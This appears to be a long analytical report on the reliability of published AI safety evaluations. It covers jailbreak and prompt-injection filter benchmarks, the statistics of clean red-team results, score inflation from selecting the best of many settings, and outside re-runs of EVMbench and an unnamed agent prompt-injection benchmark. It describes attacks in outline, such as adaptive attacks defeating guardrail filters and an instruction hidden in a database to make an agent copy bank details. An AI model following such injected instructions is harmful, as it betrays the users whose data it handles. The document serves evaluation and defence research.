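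By the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues, the 1% and the 95% measure different quantities. The 1% describes an attacker who copies old attacks, and the 95% describes one with time, money and detailed feedback. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also warn that their results aren't comparable across safeguards, because the benchmarks and attacks differed, so PIGuard's 71% does not make it the best of the 12. The 95% also doesn't estimate the share of everyday attacks that would get through. The original papers went wrong if they let readers apply the 1% to the stronger attacker, which is hard to avoid when a safeguard's name appears beside a number near zero.

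Tests of this weaker kind are common. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only known risks that the designers had defined in advance, often with fixed prompts. Another 33 searched for new examples of familiar risks. Designers stated which risks they had left out in only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

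Developers should test for known risks, but it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of safety in general. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly on a pass-or-fail rate, which gives a rude remark and a usable weapon design the same weight. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those included a justification for the levels used. Even a perfect refusal rate on such a test wouldn't show how much harm the model does, because that also depends on how often people make dangerous requests and what they do with the answers.

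### What a clean result can show

The most reassuring headline number is a zero, and a zero can be accurate, repeatable and still support very little. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much. Suppose a model gives no harmful responses in $n$ independent tests. If its true harm rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

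$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

AdvBench has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, we can say with 95% confidence that it responds harmfully to fewer than about 0.57% of such prompts. With 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. The developer can't claim from either result that the model never gives a harmful response. A model that responds harmfully to one in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520, and would give about 1,000 harmful responses to the next million prompts of the same kind.

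Kaur goes on to ask how far such a result should change anyone's mind. Take two hypotheses: the model has an elevated harm rate $p$, or it has half that rate, which is acceptable. The clean result multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

A value near 1 means that the result is almost equally likely under both hypotheses, so it provides almost no evidence for either. Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can shift the odds within a given budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence in the model's favour, so $\Lambda_0$ is the ceiling on reassurance. Rescoring or repackaging the same verdicts can't raise it.

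Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that the model has an elevated rate. If that rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts gives $\Lambda_0 \approx 0.073$, and the probability drops from 50% to about 7%. If the rate is 0.1%, $\Lambda_0$ is about 0.77 and the probability drops only to about 44%. At 0.01%, the probability barely moves from 50%.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes 520 prompts | Factor by which a pass cuts the odds | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
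|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 1.03 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 460,514 |

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety when the harm is rarer, and the number of prompts needed to compensate soon becomes impractical. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result lowers the odds that a model has the elevated rate by less than half once that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is that rare, because nobody has measured it well. But if it is, a larger benchmark won't be enough to show that a model is safe, and developers will need other evidence.

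The same arithmetic can be used to answer critics who dismiss benchmarks altogether. If a bad model commits a harm 1% of the time, AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to cut the odds that a model is bad more than tenfold, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than any developer currently makes. Kaur adds, correctly, that a clean result is then stronger evidence than a single failure, but both results count in the model's favour. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure is also better than expected. A single failure counts against the model only if the bad model's harm rate is below about 0.27%.

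These calculations assume independent tests. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten that share a template, and responses within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they carry roughly as much information as 274 independent prompts. If the judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of all harmful responses, the judge-error formula doubles the upper bound on the harm rate from 0.57% to about 1.15%. The worst language-model judge Gao tested had a recall of 0.06. With that recall, a run of 520 prompts with no responses flagged as harmful would be compatible with a harm rate of nearly 10%.

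The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the benchmarks were designed to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. A better comparison would use a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no public one.

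With stronger attacks, it takes less testing to learn something from a clean result. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe change by a factor of $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. With $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.1$, one failed campaign cuts the odds ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if $q_0$ is 0.85, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by less than ninefold, because the attack succeeds against nearly every system and its failures are mostly luck. These rates are illustrative, and a hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each count as a single campaign.

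A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show how informative a failed attack would be. Nasr and colleagues' methods beat the safeguards they tried, which suggests a high $q_1$. Estimating $q_0$ would require a safeguard known to be adequate, and none of the 12 they tested qualifies.

### What the critics needed in order to find the flaws

Supporters of release can fairly reply that critics found many of these flaws because the original researchers had published enough for them to look. Huang and colleagues described their procedure closely enough for a reader to count 392 responses on one side and one on the other. They also released their requests and judging models, so Chouldechova and colleagues could rerun the experiment. Chu and colleagues published their 160 requests, so anyone could see that some were harmless. If either team had published only a headline number, it would have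 been just as wrong and much harder to challenge.

Missing materials also limited what the critics could establish. Chouldechova and colleagues did not use the same judge as Chu and colleagues, so they could not say whether 50 plain retries match the best jailbreak. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked enough detail, and they warn that repairing a bad comparison afterwards usually requires very detailed records. Nasr and colleagues likewise urge anyone who proposes a safeguard to release its code and make it easy for others to test attacks against it.

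Kaur uses Anthropic's report on Claude 2 to show what a missing count can hide. The report states that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts (1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response is what matters in use, because users receive responses, and readers cannot calculate it. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

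The critics did not need every detail to be published, however. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product, and Nasr and colleagues broke it without its code by using its verdicts and confidence scores as feedback. Permission to attack the running system was more useful for finding that kind of flaw than the vendor's original prompts. Kaur's proposed reporting form consists mostly of counts and error estimates, such as the number of independent tests, the number of responses to each prompt and how often the attack succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. A developer, or an evaluator who runs a closed test, could publish all of these while keeping every prompt secret.

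## Why developers and vendors publish headline numbers, and what inflates them

A company could publish Kaur's counts and error estimates without revealing any prompts, but most announce little more than a percentage, partly for good reasons.

### The case for a single figure

Buyers and regulators can do more with a rough figure they can compare than with a careful account that doesn't allow comparison. A hospital choosing a filter for its chatbot may have three vendors to compare, nobody on staff who has ever scored a jailbreak, and a board that will spend a few minutes on the decision. A regulator that wants to act once a model becomes dangerous needs a numerical threshold. Defenders of headline numbers also argue that writing a long methods report for every release adds little safety, because hardly anyone reads one. That is plausible, but it is a guess about buyers' habits.

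A single figure is also easier to disprove than a slogan, because others can test a claim like "blocks 95% of attacks" but not one like "industry-leading protection". Nasr and colleagues could show how badly 12 safeguards had been oversold because most of them had a published attack success rate near zero.

Public scores can change behaviour too. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round of a project that scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. In the 2024 round, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions. They did so partly because the researchers had asked them for written reports that year, but the prospect of a public score probably helped.

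Full release, however, costs money and gives away secrets. MLCommons had to buy its prompts from three suppliers. Rivals could use a vendor's corpus to learn which attacks the vendor knows about, infer which it doesn't, and train their own filters. Answering questions also takes time. Wan and colleagues gave companies four weeks to prepare their reports, with up to two more on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy.

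These are good reasons to publish one figure, but not to let the vendor choose it. A vendor that publishes one figure can still state, in a paragraph, how many prompts it used, how many attempts it allowed and how many settings it tried. Figures from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same test.

In 2024, developers rarely published safety results based entirely on disclosed data. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models and checked which ones developers used. They looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Sixteen releases reported quantitative safety results, but 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data, including three that used only undisclosed data. Across all 29 releases, developers used only 14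 open datasets, six of them just once.

Comparing 14 with 144 exaggerates the neglect, because the review ran until December and some of the datasets came out after the models. A bigger problem for defenders of headline numbers is that only 13 of the 29 releases included a result on any open safety dataset. For at least four in five pairs of models, a buyer could not have found an open test that both developers had reported.

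### The best of ten equal settings

A headline number can be too high even when every measurement behind it is honest. Suppose a safeguard's true block rate is 90% under each of ten settings, such as ten wordings of the filter's instructions. Its developers test each setting on 200 fresh prompts and announce the best result, which will probably be above 90% by chance.

The block rate in a single test varies by chance, with a standard error of

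$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx 0.0212$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. If the ten results roughly follow a normal distribution, the best of them will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. That figure is the expected maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with density $\varphi$ and cumulative distribution $\Phi$:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 10\,z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{9}\,dz \approx 1.54$$

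The expected headline number is therefore

$$0.90 + 1.54 \times 0.0212 \approx 0.933$$

An exact binomial calculation gives 93.1%, so the approximation is good enough. The three-point difference makes the share of attacks that get through appear to fall from 10% to about 7%, a drop of nearly a third. The best of the ten results will exceed 90% in all but about one case in 500. A confidence interval gives less protection than usual, because the 95% Wilson interval around the best result lies entirely above the true rate about 16% of the time, compared with about 2% for a single test.

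The developers' mistake was using the same score both to choose the setting and to measure it. Testing the chosen setting on 200 new prompts would bring the expected result back to 90%. Using 2,000 prompts per setting would also reduce the inflation, giving an expected headline number of 91.0%. If the developers tested all ten settings on the same 200 prompts, the scores would tend to rise and fall together and the inflation would be smaller.

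Some settings really are better than others, and developers should look for them. Part of the top-scoring setting's lead is therefore real. But luck usually contributes too, and a reader who doesn't know how many settings the developers tried can't estimate how much.

Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. Suppose the developers keep one setting, test it on 200 fresh prompts at a time, and stop at the first round with a block rate of 93% or more. Each round has about a 9% chance of reaching that figure, so they will need about 11 rounds on average. They may do this without realising it, because people look for bugs and rerun the test after a disappointing score but seldom after a pleasing one.

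### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that measures what users like, not safety. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score and rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many unreleased versions at once and publish the score of only one. For January to March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, it identified 27 private versions from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

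If $\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N$ are the measured scores of $N$ versions drawn from the same distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N\}\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

for any version $k$, provided that there are at least two versions and the scores vary at all. The ten equal settings are a special case. Singh and colleagues also showed in a simulation that a company with weaker models on average can outrank a stronger rival if it submits several versions and the rival submits only one.

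To test this on the real leaderboard, they entered two identical copies of a small model without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was noise, but a company allowed to withdraw a score could have kept the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

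It is less clear how much companies gained in practice. The paper describes its main simulation inconsistently, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would add less. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, the standard error is about ten points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high. Votes cast after the release would gradually remove this gain, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's users liked best.

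Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to choose its best-scoring version, but not how much it gained by doing so. Several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard. The researchers accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the organisers to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

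There is only suggestive evidence that the same practice inflates safety results. Outsiders could count Meta's versions because the models were answering questions on a public website. When a developer runs safety tests on its own computers, outsiders can't count the attempts, and the developer can discard a score without an organiser's permission.

### Choosing the test and the statistic

A vendor can also raise its headline number by choosing which test to quote. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, set out in 2024 to compare products that detect malicious prompts. They found four open-source products and nine proprietary ones, and asked the owners of the nine for a trial or limited access. Only four of the nine offered free trials, and Palit and Woods tested seven products in all.

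A vendor that ignores such a request may fear the result, or its sales team may see no point in helping two academics who aren't potential customers, so the refusals don't show that the untested products were worse. But because of them, the vendors largely decided which products appeared in the comparison.

Palit and Woods wrote or generated 500 prompts, 379 of them attacks and 121 harmless. They ran each prompt once by itself and once with an imagined application's system prompt in front, then added a public dataset from the company Deepset. They also asked an ordinary language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to classify the same prompts. The table compares GPT-3.5 Turbo with Lakera Guard, one of the two products they rated best overall. Accuracy is the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a filter classifies correctly.

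| Test | Lakera Guard: accuracy | Lakera Guard: false alarms | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | GPT-3.5 Turbo: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts alone | 60.8% | 5.7% | 84.8% | 43.8% |
| New prompts with system prompt | 74.6% | 14.0% | 78.4% | 85.9% |
| Deepset prompts | 87.9% | 0.7% | 72.0% | 43.1% |

Lakera could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of 61%, 75% or 88%. Palit and Woods suggest that the products did better on the Deepset prompts because the attacks were simpler, or because vendors had trained on that public dataset. But much of Lakera's improvement came from the smaller share of attacks, which made up 40% of the Deepset prompts and 76% of the new ones. Lakera Guard was much better at passing harmless prompts than at catching attacks. With the same detection and false alarm rates as on the new prompts, the change of mix alone would have raised its accuracy from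 61% to about 77%.

Accuracy is a poor statistic for the new prompts, because a filter that flagged everything would have scored 75.8%, higher than Lakera Guard in both versions of the test. In real use, most prompts are harmless. If 1% were attacks and the error rates were the same as for the new prompts alone, Lakera Guard's accuracy would be about 94% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's about 57%, which reverses their order.

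Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield had a precision of 100% on the Deepset prompts, so every prompt it flagged was an attack. Its recall was 38.9%, so it missed more than six in ten attacks. A press release that gave only the precision would have been accurate but misleading.

These products may have changed since 2024, so the figures are no guide to which one to buy now. Palit and Woods also based their attacks on researchers' examples rather than records of real attackers, so even their own tests are an uncertain guide to how the products performed in use.

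### Results with and without safeguards

A safeguard's effect is the difference between two results, so a company can make the effect look larger or smaller by choosing what to compare the safeguard with. *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* describes how this might work in a sale. A vendor runs automated attacks on a customer's unprotected chatbot, alarms the customer by showing what the chatbot can be made to say, then offers a filter that it claims catches nearly everything. Schulhoff says automated attacks always find something, so almost any product can beat the unprotected baseline. The filter's score often comes from a weak static test.

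Schulhoff has run large prompt-hacking competitions and knows the industry well, but he calls his account of the sale "somewhat speculative", and it rests on his impressions rather than systematic data on what vendors do. He also sells training and attack testing to the same customers.

There is better evidence about model developers. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a FAR.AI post, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) checked whether developers had published tests of dangerous capabilities both before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Anthropic had published results for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but not for the finished models. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta offered one vague sentence about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1. Röttger and colleagues found that Anthropic did publish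 some refusal tests for Claude 3.5, so results with safeguards were not completely absent.

A model may give little dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to answer, so readers need separate results for knowledge and refusal. In an invented example, one model knows the answers to 70% of dangerous questions and agrees to answer half of all dangerous questions. Another knows 35% and agrees to answer all of them. If knowledge and willingness are independent, both models give useful dangerous answers 35% of the time and have the same headline number. But if an attacker gets past all refusals, the first model's rate rises to 70% while the second's stays at 35%.

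Bowen and colleagues applied this distinction to four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The researchers had no access to the models without their safeguards, so they used questions innocuous enough not to trigger those safeguards. They describe the exercise as a proof of concept. The models are now old, and some of these developers may report more today.

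### Two true scores for one model

Even when two scores for a model are public, people may remember only one. In an invented example, an independent organisation tests a new model on a set of puzzles. The model solves 60% of them with the harness the organisation uses for every company's models, and 95% with a harness that the model's developer designed. The organisation publishes both scores, and the developer announces the higher one.

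Both scores are true, but they support different claims. Following OpenAI's playbook, the developer could cite 95% as evidence of what the model can do if a capable user could reasonably build the same setup. To compare the model with a rival's, it should cite the score from the shared harness. If the rival's model scored 30% on that harness, comparing that score with 95% would suggest a lead of 65 points, when the like-for-like lead was 30.

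Readers can see the difference only because the organisation published both scores. A filter vendor that tests its own product with two harnesses can publish only the better result, and its customers would have no reason to suspect that a second one existed.

### Who pays when only one company discloses

Suppose two vendors sell filters that each block 90% of attacks. The first chooses a setting, runs a fresh test of it, and publishes its method along with the result, 90%. The second announces 93%, the best of ten results. A customer who compares only the headline numbers buys the second filter, which is less well documented. The first vendor has done extra work, shown its rival which attacks it tests for, and lost the sale, while most of the benefit of its disclosure has gone to others, including researchers and the rival.

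This would change if customers treated silence as a bad sign. The company with the best product would then gain by disclosing. Customers would expect less of the remaining companies, so the best of those would want to disclose too, and eventually only the worst would have a reason to stay silent. But this only works if customers notice what is missing and know that a company could have published it. The hospital board may not do either if it has only a few minutes to spend.

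Wan and colleagues' index offers mixed evidence on whether business customers reward openness. The three highest scorers, IBM (95 out of 100), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But one company refused to take part, saying that this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. That is a reasonable guess, but the index covers only 13 companies and has no data on what their customers wanted, which is too little to confirm it.

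The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had replaced 55 of the 100 questions, kept only nine unchanged, made several of the others stricter and scored a different group of companies. Only three questions directly cover whether outsiders have the code and prompts to rerun a company's tests. The average is itself a headline number, and quoting its fall without these details suggests a larger change in companies' behaviour than the index can show.

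Participation is a cleaner measure. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted submitted reports. In 2025, only seven of 23 did. Some companies also withheld information they had once shared. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model. It did not publish them in 2025 but still finished in the top three. This suggests that a public score had not made disclosure worthwhile for most companies, though it doesn't prove that companies stopped disclosing because their rivals did.

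Openness can also attract criticism that a more secretive company avoids. Vishwarupe and colleagues criticised the release of Claude Mythos Preview, though they also described it as an example of the most cooperative disclosure regime then observable. Their complaint was fair, since parts of the risk report were redacted, but they could point to the redactions only because Anthropic had published the report.

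The vendor that announced 90% therefore depends on somebody checking its rival's 93%. If a fresh test of the rival's filter also gives about 90%, customers can see that the two products are equally good and that only the first vendor's figure was accurate.

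## What happened when outsiders re-ran published safety results

Customers will discover that a rival's 93% result is inflated only if somebody has the materials and a reason to check it. In 2026, outsiders audited or re-ran several published results and found errors. The original authors seem not to have responded publicly, and some of the outsiders withheld details that others would need to check their work.

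### Two checks of EVMbench

EVMbench tests how well AI agents find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money. OpenAI built it with Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and OtterSec, a security company, partly to track how dangerous AI hacking is becoming. They launched it on 18 February 2026 and released almost everything an outsider needs to re-run it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the release includes the tasks and the harness. Yukseloglu (2026) adds in *EVMbench* that each task has an answer key to verify that it can be solved.

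Most of the 120 flaws came from public contests in which independent auditors compete to find bugs. At launch, the best agent at detection found 45.6% of the flaws, and the best at exploitation scored 72.2% on a smaller set of 24.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a review 12 days later. Its researchers read the items from audits dated after August 2025, which the leading models were least likely to have seen in training. They concluded that four flaws labelled high severity are not real, because the attacks described would fail. One attack relies on a subtraction that goes below zero and wraps round to a huge number, but the contract's programming language cancels any transaction in which that happens. Another cancels an order twice to collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases a record that the second needs.

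All four items concern contracts for Tempo, a payments blockchain. EVMbench took its Tempo scenarios from the blockchain's own security audits, not from a public contest. That made the items less likely to be in training data, but probably also meant fewer people had been able to dispute them.

OpenZeppelin also warned of contamination. Most of the items come from audits in 2024 and 2025, and the training data runs to May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2. The harness blocks web access, so an agent can't look up the answers, but it may have memorized them in training. These dates show that a model could have trained on an audit report, but not whether it did or whether that raised its score.

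OpenZeppelin ran no agents, so it had no corrected scores. It said that four wrong items were enough to reorder a leaderboard, and arithmetic partly supports this. An agent credited with 57 of the 120 flaws scores 47.5%. Removing the four disputed items would change its score to 45.7% if it had received credit for all of them, or 49.1% if it had received credit for none. A shift of about two points can change the order of agents with similar scores, but this agent would still find nearly half of the flaws. OpenZeppelin checked only part of the set, and the rest may contain more errors.

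*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) describes a re-run that began before that review appeared. Zhou co-founded BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, and Peng did the work as an intern there. The re-run used the same 120 flaws, isolated environments and judge, but tested more combinations of model, settings and scaffold.

| | Original test | BlockSec re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 14 | 26 for detection, 15 for exploitation |
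| Best detection score | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| Best exploit score | 72.2% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 61.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| Exploit scores of GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% at best | 41.4% to 49.7% |

The re-run reproduced the best detection score, making it one of the few published re-runs to confirm a headline number. It did not reproduce the exploit score, as GPT-5.3-Codex scored more than 22 points below its published figure at all four levels of reasoning effort. A single run on 24 flaws could easily be ten points off by chance, but chance alone is less likely to lower all four runs by so much.

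Luck and hosting differences could also have contributed. The 72.2% was the highest score in the original test, so luck had probably raised it, just as it would raise the top score among ten equally good settings. Peng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosting companies whose settings may have differed from OpenAI's. The scores alone can't show how much each factor mattered.

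The judge is unlikely to explain the difference in results. A program scores the exploit tasks by checking whether money has moved, so no language model is involved. For the detection tasks, Peng and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-5, on reports they had deliberately altered. It accepted all 120 reports that still identified the right flaw. It wrongly accepted three of 120 that did not, and four of 120 wrong reports that opened with a statement that they were correct. GPT-5 also wrote the altered reports, so real ones may be harder to judge.

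The re-run also suggested that some of the differences between models in the original test came from the scaffold. OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, beat the model developer's scaffold in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. If the choice of scaffold made no difference, OpenCode would still win at least five of six about 11% of the time. Peng and colleagues ran most combinations only once, so this evidence is only tentative.

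### A new test of the same claim

To avoid contamination, Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real attacks on smart contracts, all more recent than the release of every model they tested. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it, or 65%. Seven of the eight agents did better on the new cases than on EVMbench, though their scores should have fallen if memory explained most of their EVMbench detection scores. This counts against memory as the main explanation but doesn't rule it out, because each new case contained only one flaw and the new flaws may have been easier to find.

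When five agents tried to exploit the flaws, however, with six hours for each of the 22 cases, none carried out a profitable attack in 110 tries. Peng and colleagues say this directly contradicts the conclusion of EVMbench's builders that finding flaws, not exploiting them, is the main obstacle for agents. That conclusion had some support from an experiment in which hints raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

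The contradiction is less direct than Peng and colleagues suggest. Their agents received no hints and had to make a profit on a copy of the real blockchain, so the test required both finding a flaw and exploiting it under harder conditions. A direct test would have told the agents what the flaw was. Still, some of these agents had found more than half of the flaws in the detection test, so they should have managed a few attacks if finding flaws were the only obstacle. For any one agent, 22 failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The result applies only to models released by 19 February 2026.

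In a post quoted by The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), Zhou compared EVMbench's 72% with BlockSec's 0%. The 0% comes from the new, harder test, and the best score on the original tasks was 61.1%, but a reader could easily conclude from the comparison that the original result had collapsed when repeated.

### A correction without a notice

The Block quotes no reply from OpenAI or Paradigm, but OpenAI's figures later changed. At launch, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark*, EVMbench contained 120 smart contract flaws, and the exploit scores were 72.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31.9% for the older GPT-5. By July, OpenAI's announcement gave 117 flaws and scores of 71.0% and 33.3%. The announcement was still dated 18 February and had no correction notice or mention of OpenZeppelin.

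The new scores are what one would expect if the builders had removed a single flaw from the exploit set. On 24 flaws, 72.2% is 17.33 points and 31.9% is about 7.67. Taking away one flaw for which GPT-5.3-Codex had full credit and GPT-5 had none gives

$$\frac{17.33 - 1}{24 - 1} = 71.0\% \qquad \frac{7.67 - 0}{24 - 1} = 33.3\%$$

Other changes could produce the same figures. Even if this reconstruction is right, readers can't tell whether OpenZeppelin's review prompted the change, or why the total fell by three when OpenZeppelin had disputed four items. Anyone who quoted 72.2% in February would also have no reason to check the figure again.

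### Attacks that never reached the agent

OpenZeppelin could dispute individual items because it could read them. In other cases, an auditor has the code but no record of the original runs. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026), an independent researcher, audited a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents that read emails and files and query databases. Shaw does not name the benchmark. Its authors had saved only overall percentages, so Shaw had to look for mistakes by comparing the code with the test data.

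The harness was supposed to plant each attack in something the agent would read, but it did so only when a description of the location matched one of four exact phrases. For 39 of the 43 attacks, nothing matched, and the harness ran the test with default content without giving a warning. The figures therefore came mostly from one crude attack repeated dozens of times, though they were presented as the results of a varied set.

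The harness also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever the agent did with it. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a supplier in a database, and an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy bank details from the same database. An agent that ignores the hidden instruction and looks up the supplier has still used the database tool, so the harness would record a successful attack.

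The shared test environment also lacked files that some harmless tasks needed, and the harness recorded the resulting errors as tasks that the safeguard had wrongly blocked. The clearest warning sign was that the harness reported a high rate of wrongly blocked tasks even with no safeguard in place to block them.

These mistakes were hard to notice because the tests ran without crashing and produced plausible percentages. A score of 62.8% for a small open model matched the common belief that such models are easy to hijack. If the harness had produced 0% or 100% for every model, someone would probably have looked for a bug.

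To measure the effect of the scoring mistake, Shaw ran attacks through a corrected harness, saved the logs and scored them under both rules. Counting by tool gave an attack success rate of 21.7% over 258 runs. Counting only actions that achieved the attacker's goal gave 1.2%, and the two rules gave different results on 53 runs. The logs came from Shaw's own tests of two models, so the gap shows how much the faulty rule can inflate a success rate, but it doesn't measure the error in each of the benchmark's original figures.

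Shaw also retested Llama 3.1-8B, the small model with the reported rate of 62.8%. This time the attack reached the agent in 41 of 43 cases, and the agent never followed it. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 out of 43 has an upper bound of about 8%. Shaw rightly warns that this doesn't mean the model is safe, because the attacks were subtle and nobody had adapted them to the model. The new attacks differed from the one the old harness had mostly delivered, so the fall from 62.8% to zero reflects both a fairer scoring rule and a different test.

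Another small model, Gemma 4-12B, had appeared unable to use tools at all, and every harmless task was counted as wrongly blocked. In Shaw's check, it completed all ten simple tool-use tasks. It had looked incapable because the old test environment was missing files and records.

Shaw released the new harness, which won't start a test if it can't find where an attack should go. But Shaw is withholding the full attack sets and per-case results until the archival version of the paper is public, to avoid premature exposure. Until then, outsiders can't recompute the 21.7% or the 1.2%.

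Shaw says the aim of the audit is to correct the scientific record, but leaving the benchmark unnamed works against that. People who rely on the benchmark don't know its results are suspect, and its authors have no public criticism to answer. Shaw reports no reply from them. The faults Shaw describes are in the harness, so naming the benchmark would have given attackers little help.

### Published attack rates that MLCommons could not match

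MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate grades, tested 12 jailbreaks on eight open-weight models (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*). The jailbreaks came from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions. To choose the settings for each one, the team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 harmful requests and three models. In some cases it could not reproduce the attack success rates in the original papers.

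MLCommons does not say how many rates it failed to reproduce, which ones they were or how large the gaps were. It does suggest several reasons:

- Researchers define success differently, and even those who agree on a definition may use different judges.
- Some of the jailbreaks are several years old, and newer models may resist them better.
- A jailbreak optimised against one model often works less well on others.

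All of these explanations are plausible, and none requires a mistake in the original paper. The definition alone can account for a very large gap, as Nguyen and colleagues' tests of the low-resource-language attack showed. MLCommons changed the requests, the models and the judge together. To build its benchmark, it needed to know whether each jailbreak worked under these new conditions. Checking whether a published rate was right would require testing the original model with the original judge.

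MLCommons looked for the settings with the highest success rates, which tends to inflate the results. Where a rate still fell short of the published one, the jailbreak probably did perform worse under the new conditions.

MLCommons keeps detailed records of each jailbreak's origin, settings, code and test results, but doesn't publish them because, it argues, that would help attackers and let developers train against the test. Authorised auditors and researchers can apply to see the evidence. So far a member organisation has reviewed the jailbreak code, which is a useful check but not a fully independent one.

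Because the papers are unnamed, the original researchers also can't explain the difference or fix a mistake, and other researchers may waste time on the same jailbreaks. Naming the papers would have revealed part of the secret test, but reporting how many published rates were checked and how many could not be matched would have revealed almost nothing.

### An error rate that does not fit the results

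MLCommons does publish its scoring rules and the judge's error rates, which lets readers carry out one revealing check. The judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the responses is truly harmful, Chouldechova and colleagues' formula gives a flagged share of

$$0.836\,\alpha + 0.379\,(1-\alpha)$$

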